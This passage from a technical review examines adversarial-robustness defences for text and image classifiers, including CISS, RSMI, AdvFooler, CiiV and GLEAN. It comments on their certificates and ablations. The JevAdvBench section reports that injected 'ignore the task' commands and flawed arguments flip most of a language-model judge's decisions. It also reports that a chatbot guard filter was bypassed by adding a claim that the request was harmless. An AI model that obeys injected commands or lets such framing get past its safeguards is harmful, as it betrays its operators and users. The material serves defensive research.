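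Testing the same trained copy of CISS on three versions of the 500 original reviews would separate these explanations. The first version would be untouched, the second passed through the attack software without edits, and the third edited. A low score on the untouched reviews would suggest a problem with the labels or a badly trained copy. If the score first dropped on the second version, the input format would be the cause. If it dropped only with the edits, that would mean CISS is fragile, and a further run with the same number of random edits would show whether the choice of edits mattered.

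Zhang and colleagues also tested the version of Text-CRS designed for insertions, which, like CISS, relies on Gaussian noise, on all five attacks. On IMDB it scored between 77.4% and 87.0%. Gaussian noise in a vector space therefore doesn't necessarily fail on long reviews, so if CISS is fragile, the cause would have to be something more specific to it, such as its encoder.

### Which edits the noise should cover

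The smoothing theorem holds for any move in the latent space, whatever edit caused it. If the right label has 95% of the votes at $s(x)$, it is guaranteed to keep 74% after a move of $\sigma$, but only a useless 9% after a move of $3\sigma$. Insertions and paraphrases lack a certificate only because nobody has calculated an upper limit on how far they move $s(x)$. CISS should resist those that move $s(x)$ by less than about $\sigma$, but the noise should not reliably protect against those that move it several times as far.

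The distance depends on the encoder. For example, an encoder might calculate one output for each word position from the word there and its two neighbours. If every output that changes moves by the same distance $a$, the total distance is $a$ times the square root of the number of outputs that change.

| Edit to a 200-word review | Outputs that change | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing one word | 3 | $1.7a$ |
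| Exchanging two neighbouring words | 4 | $2a$ |
| Replacing 13 scattered words | 39 | $6.2a$ |
| Adding a word at the end | 2 | $1.4a$ |
| Adding a word at the beginning | 200 | $14a$ |

Training makes $a$ small for listed synonyms. An insertion at the beginning shifts the rest of the text, so every position holds an unrelated word and $a$ would also be larger. With this encoder, CISS should handle a few swaps or local reorderings. The noise should help little when an early insertion or deletion shifts the rest of the text, or when a paraphrase changes most of the words.

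If the encoder instead averaged its outputs over the whole review, one added word would change about three terms of the average wherever it was placed, and the representation would hardly change. Zhao and colleagues describe the encoder only as a convolutional network trained with interval bounds, which is compatible with either design.

A large change in the representation doesn't always change the predicted label, though. A review with "Well," added to the front is still a normal review. Its representation may be far from the original's, but the decoder and BERT have learned from thousands of normal reviews and will probably classify it correctly. CISS should handle such edits about as well as a similar network without noise.

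On AG News and Amazon, CISS did best on reordering, which changes few outputs, and worse on insertions and deletions. This pattern fits the table, but it probably reflects the difficulty of the attacks, because SAFER, which smooths the words themselves, also did best on reordering among the four attacks that change more than synonyms. If shifted positions were a particular weakness of CISS, it should fall furthest behind SAFER on deletions, but it is ahead of SAFER on deletions on both datasets.

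Measuring the distance $\|s(x) - s(\hat{x})\|$ for every altered text would settle whether the noise provides the protection. If it does, errors should be rare at distances below about $\sigma$ and common above it, and a copy of CISS trained without noise should start to fail at shorter distances. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report these distances.

### How newer classifiers respond

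Both tests of CISS used BERT, a 2018 model whose relatives are still in use. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained one of these, a smaller version of BERT called DistilBERT, to detect spam text messages. They altered a handful of spam messages by replacing letters with digits, inserting extra spaces and adding a polite closing phrase. The model classified none of them as legitimate. They did not search for edits that would fool the model, so the result shows only that crude disguises can fail.

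Robustness to one kind of edit is a poor predictor of robustness to another. Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, attacked five BERT-type sentiment classifiers for Arabic tweets. AraBERT lost 13 points of accuracy, the least of the five, when they replaced important words with a language model's suggestions, but 80 points when they paraphrased the tweets. Replacing letters with similar-looking ones cut AraBERT's accuracy from 94% to zero but left MARBERT, another of the five, at 86%.

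Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by an average of 76 points, but many of the paraphrases were probably invalid. Alajmi and colleagues produced them with a summarising model that changed 83% of the text. In their example, a sentence meaning that a friend is someone who comforts you in hard times becomes "the friend in hard times", which drops the main statement.

After the classifiers were trained on altered texts, their accuracy on paraphrases rose by 33 to 48 points, to between 48% and 67%. AraBERT's accuracy on texts with look-alike letters was still only 21%. Edits can therefore still cause errors in a classifier that was trained on them.

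*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the most careful of the recent tests, attacked a different kind of classifier. Jev is a language model that answers a question about a text with a probability, a choice from a list or a level on a scale, and does not write text. The test used 862 questions and twelve attacks, and attacked only the questions that Jev had first answered correctly. A generator model proposed most of the edits and used Jev's responses to make further attempts. Language models then reviewed the altered texts and discarded those in which the correct answer might have changed.

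| Edit | Jev's correct decisions that flipped |
|---|---|
| New order of the answer options | 2.4% |
| Paraphrase of one sentence | 8.0% |
| Synonym substitution | 9.1% |
| Character edits | 24.1% |
| A third party's opinion | 57.5% |
| Irrelevant background | 67.4% |
| A flawed argument for a wrong answer | 77.2% |
| A command to ignore the task | 92.0% |

Sending the same question again without any edit produced a wrong answer in only 0.17% of calls.

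Synonyms and paraphrases, the edits that CISS was tested on, are now among the weaker attacks. This is partly because the review of altered texts lowered the share of decisions flipped by synonym substitution from 27.5% to 9.1%. The reviewers examined edits that had fooled a model most closely, and their verdicts agreed only moderately with a separate check by Claude Opus 5.5, so they may have rejected some valid attacks. The true rate for synonyms could be somewhat higher than 9.1%, but they still did far less damage than TextFooler did to BERT in 2019, though this comparison is loose because the tasks and the rules for valid edits differ.

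Hu and colleagues also measured how much an attacker gains from searching. In a sample of 465 question-attack pairs, the generator's first proposal succeeded in 13.1% of cases and the full search in 43.2%. For character, synonym and paraphrase edits, the first proposal succeeded in 0.8% of cases. These results are a reason to be cautious about CISS's held-out scores, because neither test is described as including a search for unfamiliar edits that fool CISS in particular.

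Edits found by attacking one model also change the decisions of others. When Hu and colleagues sent the same altered texts to eight open models, the character, synonym and paraphrase edits together flipped between 6.1% and 12.2% of correct decisions, compared with 13.4% for Jev. Added background, opinions and arguments flipped 54.4% to 90.9%. The edits were not tailored to these eight models, so the figures are lower limits on what a targeted search could flip.

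Newer models can be easier to fool than older ones. *Semantics as a Shield* (2025) tested language models on sentiment classification with an attacker's text added to the end of the prompt. GPT-5 fell from 93.0% to 47.5%, while the older GPT-4o fell only from 90.5% to 85.0%. The proposed defence replaces the labels "positive" and "negative" with other words. When the prompts included worked examples, GPT-5 scored 49.4% under attack with the ordinary labels, 58.0% on average with replacements that suggest a sentiment, and 23.3% with other replacements.

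A confidence threshold doesn't solve the problem either. Hu and colleagues simulated a service that acts on Jev's answer only if Jev's confidence is at least 0.8 and otherwise asks a person. Under attack, 23.5% of the answers it acted on were wrong. They also tested a real filter that uses Jev to block attempts to make a chatbot ignore its rules. The filter rejected one such request all three times, but let it through all three times after they inserted an argument that the request was harmless.

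CISS's noise was not designed to cover inserted arguments of this kind. The arguments and commands in the benchmark run from 30 to 180 words, so adding one to an average IMDB review could nearly double its length. Unlike a synonym, an argument also adds content. The correct label stays the same only because a careful reader would see that the argument is bad, and averaging over small random moves in a latent space does not enable a classifier to judge whether an argument is bad.

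## Separating the effect of noise from the effect of causal design

A researcher could have built CISS without knowing about confounding. Its radius formula comes from Cohen and colleagues, its bound on the encoder from Jia and colleagues, and the form of its second loss from Zhai and colleagues, none of whom used a causal graph. The ablations by Zhao and colleagues vary only $\gamma$, $m$ and $\sigma$, so they show that the second loss matters but not whether the causal reasoning behind it does. Better evidence comes from defences that use noise without a causal claim, and from causal designs that researchers have compared with plain noise.

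### Noise inside BERT

*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (Moon, Joty and colleagues, 2023) adds Gaussian noise to the outputs of several BERT layers, both in training and in use, with four noise layers and $\sigma = 0.3$ for IMDB. Its method, RSMI, which needs no synonym table, also hides suspicious words. It treats the words whose vectors change the loss most steeply as an attacker's most likely targets, and replaces some of them with a blank that BERT has to interpret from context. To choose the label, RSMI takes a vote over five noisy runs. If the vote is too close, it makes 50 copies of the text, each with a different random selection of the suspicious words hidden, and combines the results.

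Moon and colleagues attacked 1,000 IMDB reviews with TextFooler, BAE and PWWS, which takes synonyms from the WordNet dictionary.

| Method (BERT) | Unedited | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | Mean under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.6% | 5.9% | 0.6% | 27.3% | 11.3% |
| SAFER | 91.8% | 23.8% | 30.9% | 38.2% | 31.0% |
| Training on attacked texts | 92.6% | 32.0% | 36.6% | 52.1% | 40.2% |
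| RSMI, no masking in use | 91.0% | 34.9% | 57.0% | 58.4% | 50.1% |
| RSMI | 92.2% | 56.4% | 58.7% | 80.2% | 65.1% |

A noise-based defence with no causal graph can therefore more than double SAFER's accuracy under attack without losing accuracy on unedited reviews. These figures can't be compared with CISS's 78.29% under the ASCC attack, because the attacks and the permitted substitutions differ. SAFER alone scored 31.0% here and 69.2% in the CISS paper.

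The 50.1% also reflects more than noise, because that version drops the masking only when it classifies. Its training still included masked texts and also shifted the word vectors in the direction that increases the loss, which is a form of adversarial training.

Other ablations give a better idea of how much the noise contributes. Raising $\sigma$ from 0.2 to 0.4 cut the share of successful attacks from 35.3% to 24.2% and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than half a point. When Moon and colleagues kept the gradient-guided masking but removed the noise layers and the two-step sampling, at least 80.7% of attacks succeeded, however many words they masked. The noise seems to matter a lot, although removing the sampling at the same time makes the noise's own effect harder to isolate.

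### A radius theorem with the noise upside down

Moon and colleagues quote the standard radius, $\frac{\sigma}{2}(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B))$, and then give a theorem for a network with noise in $L$ places:

$$R = \frac{1}{2\sigma_1}\prod_{l=2}^{L}(1+\sigma_l^2)\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

The theorem's radius has $\sigma_1$ in the denominator, so less noise gives a larger radius. With four noise layers at $\sigma = 0.3$ and probabilities of 95% and 5%, the theorem gives a radius of about 7.1, while the standard formula with the same $\sigma$ gives 0.49. As $\sigma_1$ approaches zero, the theorem's radius grows without bound, which implies that a network with $\sigma_1$ close to zero would be immune to every attack.

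The mistake is in a change of scale. Let $h$ be the classifier's probability for one label and $H$ its average over the noise. For $\sigma = 1$, the proof correctly shows that $\Phi^{-1}(H(x))$ changes by at most 1 when $x$ moves by 1. To cover other values of $\sigma$, it defines $\tilde h(z) = h(z/\sigma)$ and adds noise $Z$ of size 1. But

$$\tilde h(\sigma x + Z) = h(x + Z/\sigma),$$

which is smoothing with noise of size $1/\sigma$. The right choice is $\tilde h(z) = h(\sigma z)$, because $\tilde h(x/\sigma + Z) = h(x + \sigma Z)$. The maximum slope is then $1/\sigma$ instead of $\sigma$, and the standard radius follows.

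The product in the theorem, which implies that every additional noise layer enlarges the radius, is also doubtful. The proof treats a layer's output as a standard bell curve, which becomes flatter when noise widens it, but BERT's layers are not bell curves. For a linear layer, averaging over the noise changes nothing, since $\mathbb{E}[W(x+\delta)] = Wx$, so the factor should be 1. The theorem also averages each layer's output before passing it on, whereas RSMI averages only the final output of the noisy network.

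A smaller guarantee still holds for the version without masking. The standard theorem applies at the first point where noise enters, if everything after that point is counted as the classifier. The guarantee then covers only changes that move BERT's vectors by less than the radius of 0.49 at that point. BERT uses 768 numbers per word, so changing each of a single word's numbers by 0.02 moves the text by $0.02\sqrt{768} \approx 0.55$. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that nothing ensures an edited text stays inside the radius. RSMI has no equivalent of CISS's $\hat{R}$, so the evidence for it is its results under attack, which the error in the theorem doesn't affect.

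### Insensitive to edits, or hard to search

Accuracy under attack can rise because fewer edits fool the classifier or because the attack fails to find the ones that do. Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, aim for the second effect. Their defence, AdvFooler, adds fresh Gaussian noise before every layer of a trained classifier at each query and needs no retraining.

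AdvFooler randomizes the drops in score that TextFooler uses to rank words. Hoang and colleagues prove that, for small noise, each drop has the correct average and a spread that grows with the noise and with the steepness of the network's output.

Suppose deleting "terrible" lowers the score by 0.30 on average, deleting "slow" lowers it by 0.20, and the noise gives each measured drop a standard deviation of 0.1. An attacker who tries each deletion once will rank the two words wrongly 24% of the time. An attacker who tries each deletion 16 times and averages the results will rank them wrongly only 0.2% of the time. The defence makes the attacker use more queries, but deleting "terrible" still lowers the score more than deleting "slow".

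Hoang and colleagues report near state-of-the-art robustness on two benchmarks, and they limit their claim to attackers who have to query the model. This limit is important because they assume the noise is small enough not to change predictions, including wrong ones. An edit that fools the original classifier by a wide margin will therefore also fool the noisy one. An attacker with a copy of the original could use it to find such an edit, then submit the edit once.

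RSMI's results probably include some of this effect. Moon and colleagues knew of the problem and averaged the classifier's scores in their main tests, because majority voting hides those scores from the attack. With voting, accuracy under TextFooler was 20.8 points higher, at 77.2%. In another test, they trained a network on texts with four randomly masked words. TextFooler succeeded in 65% of cases against a single masked copy and 83% against the average of 50 copies. A network that was insensitive to edits shouldn't become easier to attack with more averaging, and Moon and colleagues conclude that random masking mostly obstructs the attack.

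They also ran RSMI 1,000 more times, with new noise each time, on the texts that had fooled it. In a typical run, it labeled most of them correctly, so many of the attacks had succeeded only because of one favorable draw of the noise. An attacker who tested each edit over several draws would find fewer edits that work, but those edits would fool the model more reliably.

CISS's certified accuracy doesn't have this ambiguity because no search enters into it.

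### Instrumental variables

Tang and colleagues, who had warned against treating artificial noise as the confounder, built their image defence CiiV on an *instrumental variable*, which changes $X$, is independent of the confounder, and affects $Y$ only through $X$. *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network* (Kim, Lee and Ro, 2023) gives an example from the economist David Card. Ability and family background affect both education and earnings, so comparing graduates with other people doesn't isolate the effect of education. Living near a college makes people more likely to attend one and presumably doesn't affect their pay in any other way. Comparing people who grew up near a college with people who didn't can therefore show the effect of education on earnings.

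A linear model shows why this works. Let $c$ be an unrecorded confounder and $r$ the instrument, independent of each other and both with variance 1, and let

$$x = c + r, \qquad y = 2x + 3c.$$

The true effect of $x$ on $y$ is 2. Ordinary regression of $y$ on $x$ gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)} = \frac{2 \times 2 + 3 \times 1}{2} = 3.5,$$

because a high $x$ usually comes with a high $c$. Now compare cases with $r = 1$ and cases with $r = 0$. On average $c$ is the same in both groups, $x$ is higher by 1 and $y$ is higher by 2. The ratio of the two differences is the true effect, and nobody had to measure $c$.

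In CiiV the instrument is a random mask that hides part of the image. There are nine masks, each with its own centre, and each keeps more pixels near its centre than far away, much as the eye sees most sharply where it is looking. Let $\alpha_r$ be the share of the image that mask $r$ keeps and $F_r$ the network's internal features for the masked image. Training adds the penalty

$$\sum_{r_i \ne r_j} \left\|\alpha_{r_j}F_{r_i} - \alpha_{r_i}F_{r_j}\right\|.$$

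Tang and colleagues assume that causal features grow in proportion to the visible area and that the confounding part does not depend on the mask, so $F_r = \alpha_r A + B$. Substituting this into the penalty cancels $A$ and leaves $\|(\alpha_{r_j}-\alpha_{r_i})B\|$. Training therefore pushes $B$ towards zero, at least when the two masks cover areas of different sizes.

Living near a college, the instrument in Card's method, changes people's actual earnings, but covering half of a photograph doesn't change whether it shows a cat. If one put the true labels into the instrumental-variable formula, the difference in $y$ would be zero and so would the estimated effect. CiiV applies the formula to the network's own features instead. It is therefore a rule about how a network should respond to masks, and its causal content is the assumption that objects and confounders respond differently. Tang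 and colleagues acknowledge that this restricts CiiV to fragile, local patterns. It is not meant to remove a confounder such as the keyboard that usually appears next to a monitor.

They also tried CiiV on their artificial images of shapes and coloured blocks. Each block has an 80% chance of being the colour that goes with the shape and a 10% chance of being each of the other two. An attack could fool an ordinary network by recolouring the blocks, but it had to alter the shapes to fool one trained with CiiV. The test is valuable because the confounder is known, but the published comparison shows only example images and doesn't include a network trained with plain noise.

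### CiiV against plain smoothing

Tang and colleagues compared CiiV with randomized smoothing on real images, reimplementing randomized smoothing in the same code with $\sigma = 0.25$ and ten noisy copies per image. The comparison used AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks that needs no tuning, and allowed it to change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 levels. The overall score averages the accuracy on unaltered images and under four attacks.

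| Images | Defence | Unaltered | AutoAttack | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing | 83.44% | 40.10% | 59.84% |
| | CiiV | 86.89% | 43.23% | 65.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Smoothing | 54.63% | 18.50% | 33.44% |
| | CiiV | 58.88% | 23.05% | 38.69% |
| mini-ImageNet | Smoothing | 52.15% | 6.93% | 26.65% |
| | CiiV | 49.18% | 8.73% | 26.41% |

CiiV leads by two to five points under AutoAttack. On mini-ImageNet, the most complex of the three datasets, the overall scores are level, and smoothing does better (13.25% to 9.02%) against PGD, a simpler gradient-based attack.

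An ablation on CIFAR-100 comes closer to isolating the effect of the causal design. With the masks but without the penalty, accuracy under AutoAttack was 18.32%, about the same as with plain smoothing. Adding the penalty raised it to 23.05% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 61.88% to 58.88%. So the penalty improves robustness beyond what random masking achieves. It is less clear whether the causal design explains the improvement, because any penalty that makes a network respond consistently to different views of an image might help. Training with the same penalty but shuffled coverage values $\alpha_r$ would test this.

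CiiV also contains noise of its own. Before applying a mask, it adds random offsets to the image's brightness and averages $N$ such versions, with $N = 3$ in the main tests. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was 57.25% with $N = 1$ and 37.87% with $N = 5$. The second figure is lower than plain smoothing's 40.10%, so CiiV's lead on this measure depends on a noise setting. (With $N = 5$ it was still about five points more accurate on unaltered images.)

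Tang and colleagues think that a smaller $N$ suppresses more confounding patterns. But when Moon and colleagues saw robustness fade with averaging, they suspected that the attack was obstructed. Some of the other checks are reassuring. PGD drives CiiV's accuracy to zero when the permitted changes are large enough, and attacks that use no gradients do less damage than those that do. These checks make it unlikely that the robustness is entirely an illusion, but they don't show how much of the 43.23% comes from insensitivity and how much from obstruction.

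### The attack as its own instrument

Kim and colleagues use an instrumental variable without smoothing. Their instrument $Z$ is the change that an attack causes in a network's internal features. One small network learns to extract from the attacked features whatever still supports the right label, while a second searches for the changes that make this extraction hardest. Training then pulls the features of attacked images towards the extracted ones. Adding this step to five existing forms of adversarial training raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.6 to 3.9 points in all 45 combinations of method, network and dataset.

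The gains are consistent, but $Z$ is a questionable instrument. It has to be independent of the confounder, yet the causal argument is that attackers exploit confounding, and if they do, the changes they make depend on the confounder. Kim and colleagues infer independence mainly from the fact that adversarially trained networks are fairly robust, but that doesn't establish it.

Their evidence that $Z$ affects the outcome only through the attacked features is also weak. When they fed $Z$ alone into the rest of the network, accuracy was 0.0%, and they conclude that $Z$ doesn't help predict the label. But an uninformative input would give about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so a score of zero means that the network's predictions from $Z$ systematically avoid the right label. The added training step evidently helps, but these checks don't show that it helps by removing confounding.

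### A causal penalty on top of latent noise

The design closest to CISS is GLEAN, an image defence from *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (Qiao, Yin and colleagues, 2024). Like CISS, it adds Gaussian noise to an encoder's output and certifies a radius in the latent space. GLEAN builds the encoder so that a change to the image never moves its latent vector by a greater distance. The latent radius is therefore valid for the image too, without the interval bounds that CISS uses to connect the radius to the input.

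The causal part is a separate penalty, which needs training data from several sources in which the spurious correlation has different strengths. One of the tests uses handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. Colour agrees with the class for 80% of the images in the first training source and 90% in the second. A classifier that relies on colour should be more confident in the second source, with odds of 9 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. No single scaling of its output suits both, and the penalty measures this misfit:

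$$\sum_d \left( \mathcal{L}_d(f) + \lambda \left\|\nabla_w \mathcal{L}_d(w f)\right\|^2_{w=1} \right),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_d$ is the loss in source $d$ and $w$ rescales the classifier's output $f$. A feature that is equally reliable in every source, like the digit's shape, need not cause a misfit.

In the test data, Qiao and colleagues reversed the correlation, so colour pointed to the wrong class 90% of the time. They did the same with smiling and hair colour in photographs of faces, and with animals or vehicles and drawing style in pictures of objects. At $\sigma = 0.12$, the accuracies with no attack were:

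| Test | Plain smoothing | GLEAN |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, colour reversed | 18.1% | 64.3% |
| Faces, hair colour reversed | 31.0% | 62.0% |
| Objects, drawing style reversed | 33.0% | 63.0% |

Plain smoothing scored below the 50% expected from guessing in all three tests, so it followed the spurious feature. Raising the noise to $\sigma = 0.25$ lowered its accuracy on the digits to 11.7%, perhaps because noise on the pixels blurs a digit's outline more than its colour. With $\sigma$ back at 0.12, GLEAN could certify 53.2% of the digits against image changes of length 0.25, while plain smoothing could certify only 8.6%.

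When Qiao and colleagues removed GLEAN's causal penalty but kept the latent noise and the constrained encoder, it did worse on all three datasets. Removing the constraint on the encoder made little difference on the digits and helped on the object pictures, but it removed the guarantee for the input. Latent noise therefore did not make up for the missing penalty when the confounder was known and its link to the label changed. This is the most direct evidence against treating latent noise as a causal intervention, as CISS does, although it comes from images, and the object test had only 200 of them.

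GLEAN also used information that CISS lacks, namely which source each training image came from. The sources differed in exactly the correlation that changed in the test. Qiao and colleagues prove that their guarantee carries over to new sources, but only for images with the same latent representation. Whether a red 3 and a green 3 have the same representation depends on how well the penalty works.

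### Recent smoothing of language models

Work on language models since 2025 has used latent noise without treating it as a stand-in for a confounder. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) proposes RESTA, a defence for chatbots that adds noise to the vectors of the words in a user's message. It considers noise in all directions, noise that changes only a vector's length, and noise at right angles to the vector. It includes the second type because a vector's direction may carry its meaning, which strong noise in all directions would disrupt. CISS has the same problem because it needs neighbouring texts to share their content, but it relies on encoder training to solve the problem.

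*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) smooths the latent vectors of classifiers that predict named concepts and then derive the label from those concepts. It uses the certified radius of Cohen and colleagues and has no causal step.

Other methods randomise the words. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes certifying text classifiers by replacing or masking words at random, much as *CluCERT* does. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) shows that unrestricted replacement can greatly reduce accuracy. For a classifier that reads text and images together, replacing words throughout the text at a rate of 25% cut accuracy from 100% to 32%, whereas Gaussian noise on the images with $\sigma = 0.5$ cut it only to 92%. Accuracy was 95% when the replacements affected only words added at the end. This is a practical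 reason to add noise to vectors instead of words, and it doesn't depend on any view about confounders.

### The missing experiment

The direct test would be to train CISS's architecture with and without each causally motivated part, on texts whose confounder is recorded. Neither the CISS paper nor the work on RSMI, AdvFooler, CiiV or GLEAN includes this test.

The data could come from IMDB, with an invented reviewer type. The experimenter would draw a type, "severe" or "lenient", and then pick a review, with an 80% chance of a negative one for severe reviewers and 20% for lenient ones. The type would affect the text in two ways. Severe reviewers would write "film" where lenient ones write "movie", a swap that the substitution table should permit, and they would open with a stock phrase that no permitted swap can remove. At test time, the experimenter would weaken, remove and reverse the link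 between type and label, as in the experiments of Landeiro and Culotta.

| Variant | Noise | Second loss | Reviewer type in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare architecture | No | No | No |
| Noise only | Yes | No | No |
| Contraction only | No | On $\hat{R}$ alone | No |
| CISS | Yes | Yes | No |
| CISS with adjustment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CISS with false adjustment | Yes | Yes | Shuffled |

If noise stands in for the confounder, accuracy should fall less for the noise-only variant than for the bare architecture when the link reverses, and this should hold for both marks. If the protection comes from the second loss, it should cover "film" and "movie" but not the stock phrase. Since the experimenter knows the reviewer type, the back-door formula also gives a target for $p(y|do(x))$ that each variant's predictions could be compared with.

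The last two variants isolate the effect of causal design because they have the same networks, noise and losses, and differ only in whether the recorded types are true. If true types help under a shifted link but not under attack, confounding explains little of the fragility that attackers exploit. If they help in both cases, that result would provide the support the causal argument now lacks.

The attacks would have to target each variant separately, average every query over many draws of noise, and confirm each successful edit on new draws. Otherwise, the noisy variants would appear more robust than they are because the noise obstructs the search. None of this needs unusual resources, and Zhao and colleagues have published their code.
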